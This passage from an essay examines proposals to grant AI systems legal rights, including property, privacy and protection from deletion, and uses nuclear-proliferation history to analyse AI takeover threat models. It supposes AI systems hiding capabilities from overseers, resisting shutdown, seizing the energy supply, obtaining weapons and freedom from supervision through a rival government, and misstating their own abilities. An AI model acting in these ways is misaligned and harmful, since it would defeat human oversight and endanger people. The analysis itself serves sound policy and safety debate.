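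Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems broad privacy rights because the systems could "use privacy as a screen to develop new and powerful capabilities". They also oppose rights to self-improvement and unlimited copying. Under these rules, an AI system could refuse to sell a discovery but would have no general right to hide it.

Another objection is that humans may eventually have nothing that AI systems want to buy. Salib and Goldstein reply with the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour but pays an accountant $300 because half an hour of her time is worth $500. In the same way, AI systems that were short of chips might hire people to maintain their computers, even if AI systems could do the work better. But if AI systems were short of energy, which people also need, they would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and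 let humans starve. Humans could also sell resources they already own, but only until the AI systems had bought everything they wanted.

Rights could also help AI systems become powerful enough to attack. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI systems would still choose trade over a war they could probably win, as long as trade was worth more to them. Salib and Goldstein would also make the rights conditional on AI systems not using their wealth to become more dangerous. But humans could enforce this condition only if they knew what the AI systems were building. An AI group that could already hide its technology might also be able to hide that it had broken the condition.

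Some critics fear that legal rights for AI systems would stop people from switching off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law could protect AI systems from permanent deletion but still allow temporary shutdowns. Completing the legal paperwork to switch off a cooperative system may be easier than shutting down one that resists.

*Against Coercion* goes further and proposes that AI systems should permanently own their parameters and the computing power they need to exist. This might make the systems feel safer, but it would weaken one of the main ways humans could discover or stop secret research. Another objection is that a superintelligent system might accept the agreement only while it was the safest option.

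### The nuclear precedent in both directions

The history of nuclear weapons is relevant whether humans control a chokepoint or are excluded by one. At present, they are closer to controlling one. An AI group that was brilliant at design but had no factories would be somewhat like Libya, which bought a nuclear weapon design but couldn't turn it into a bomb.

But humans might not defend this advantage together, and an AI group would need only one government to supply it. In a war or an arms race, a government that feared a human rival more than it feared AI systems might give those systems weapons, factories and freedom from supervision, much as France and China gave nuclear technology to countries that shared their enemies.

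If AI systems came to run most mines and factories, humans could become the side excluded from new technology. They would be in a worse position than the Soviet Union in 1945, whose leaders knew that atomic bombs worked and had the means to build one. Humans might not know what the AI systems had invented, and might have no one who could understand or copy it.

Humans would also have less to bargain with. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares knowledge with the follower only because the follower could otherwise catch up. Humans who could no longer compete with AI systems in research or production could not threaten to catch up.

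Humans would therefore have to protect their position before they lost control of production, perhaps without knowing how close that point was. They could easily overestimate how much time they had, as American leaders did before the first Soviet nuclear test, especially if they relied on AI systems to tell them how much AI systems could do. But attacking early on mere suspicion would also be dangerous, because it could start a conflict with AI systems that had been willing to cooperate, and AI systems that survived would have more reason to hide what they discovered.
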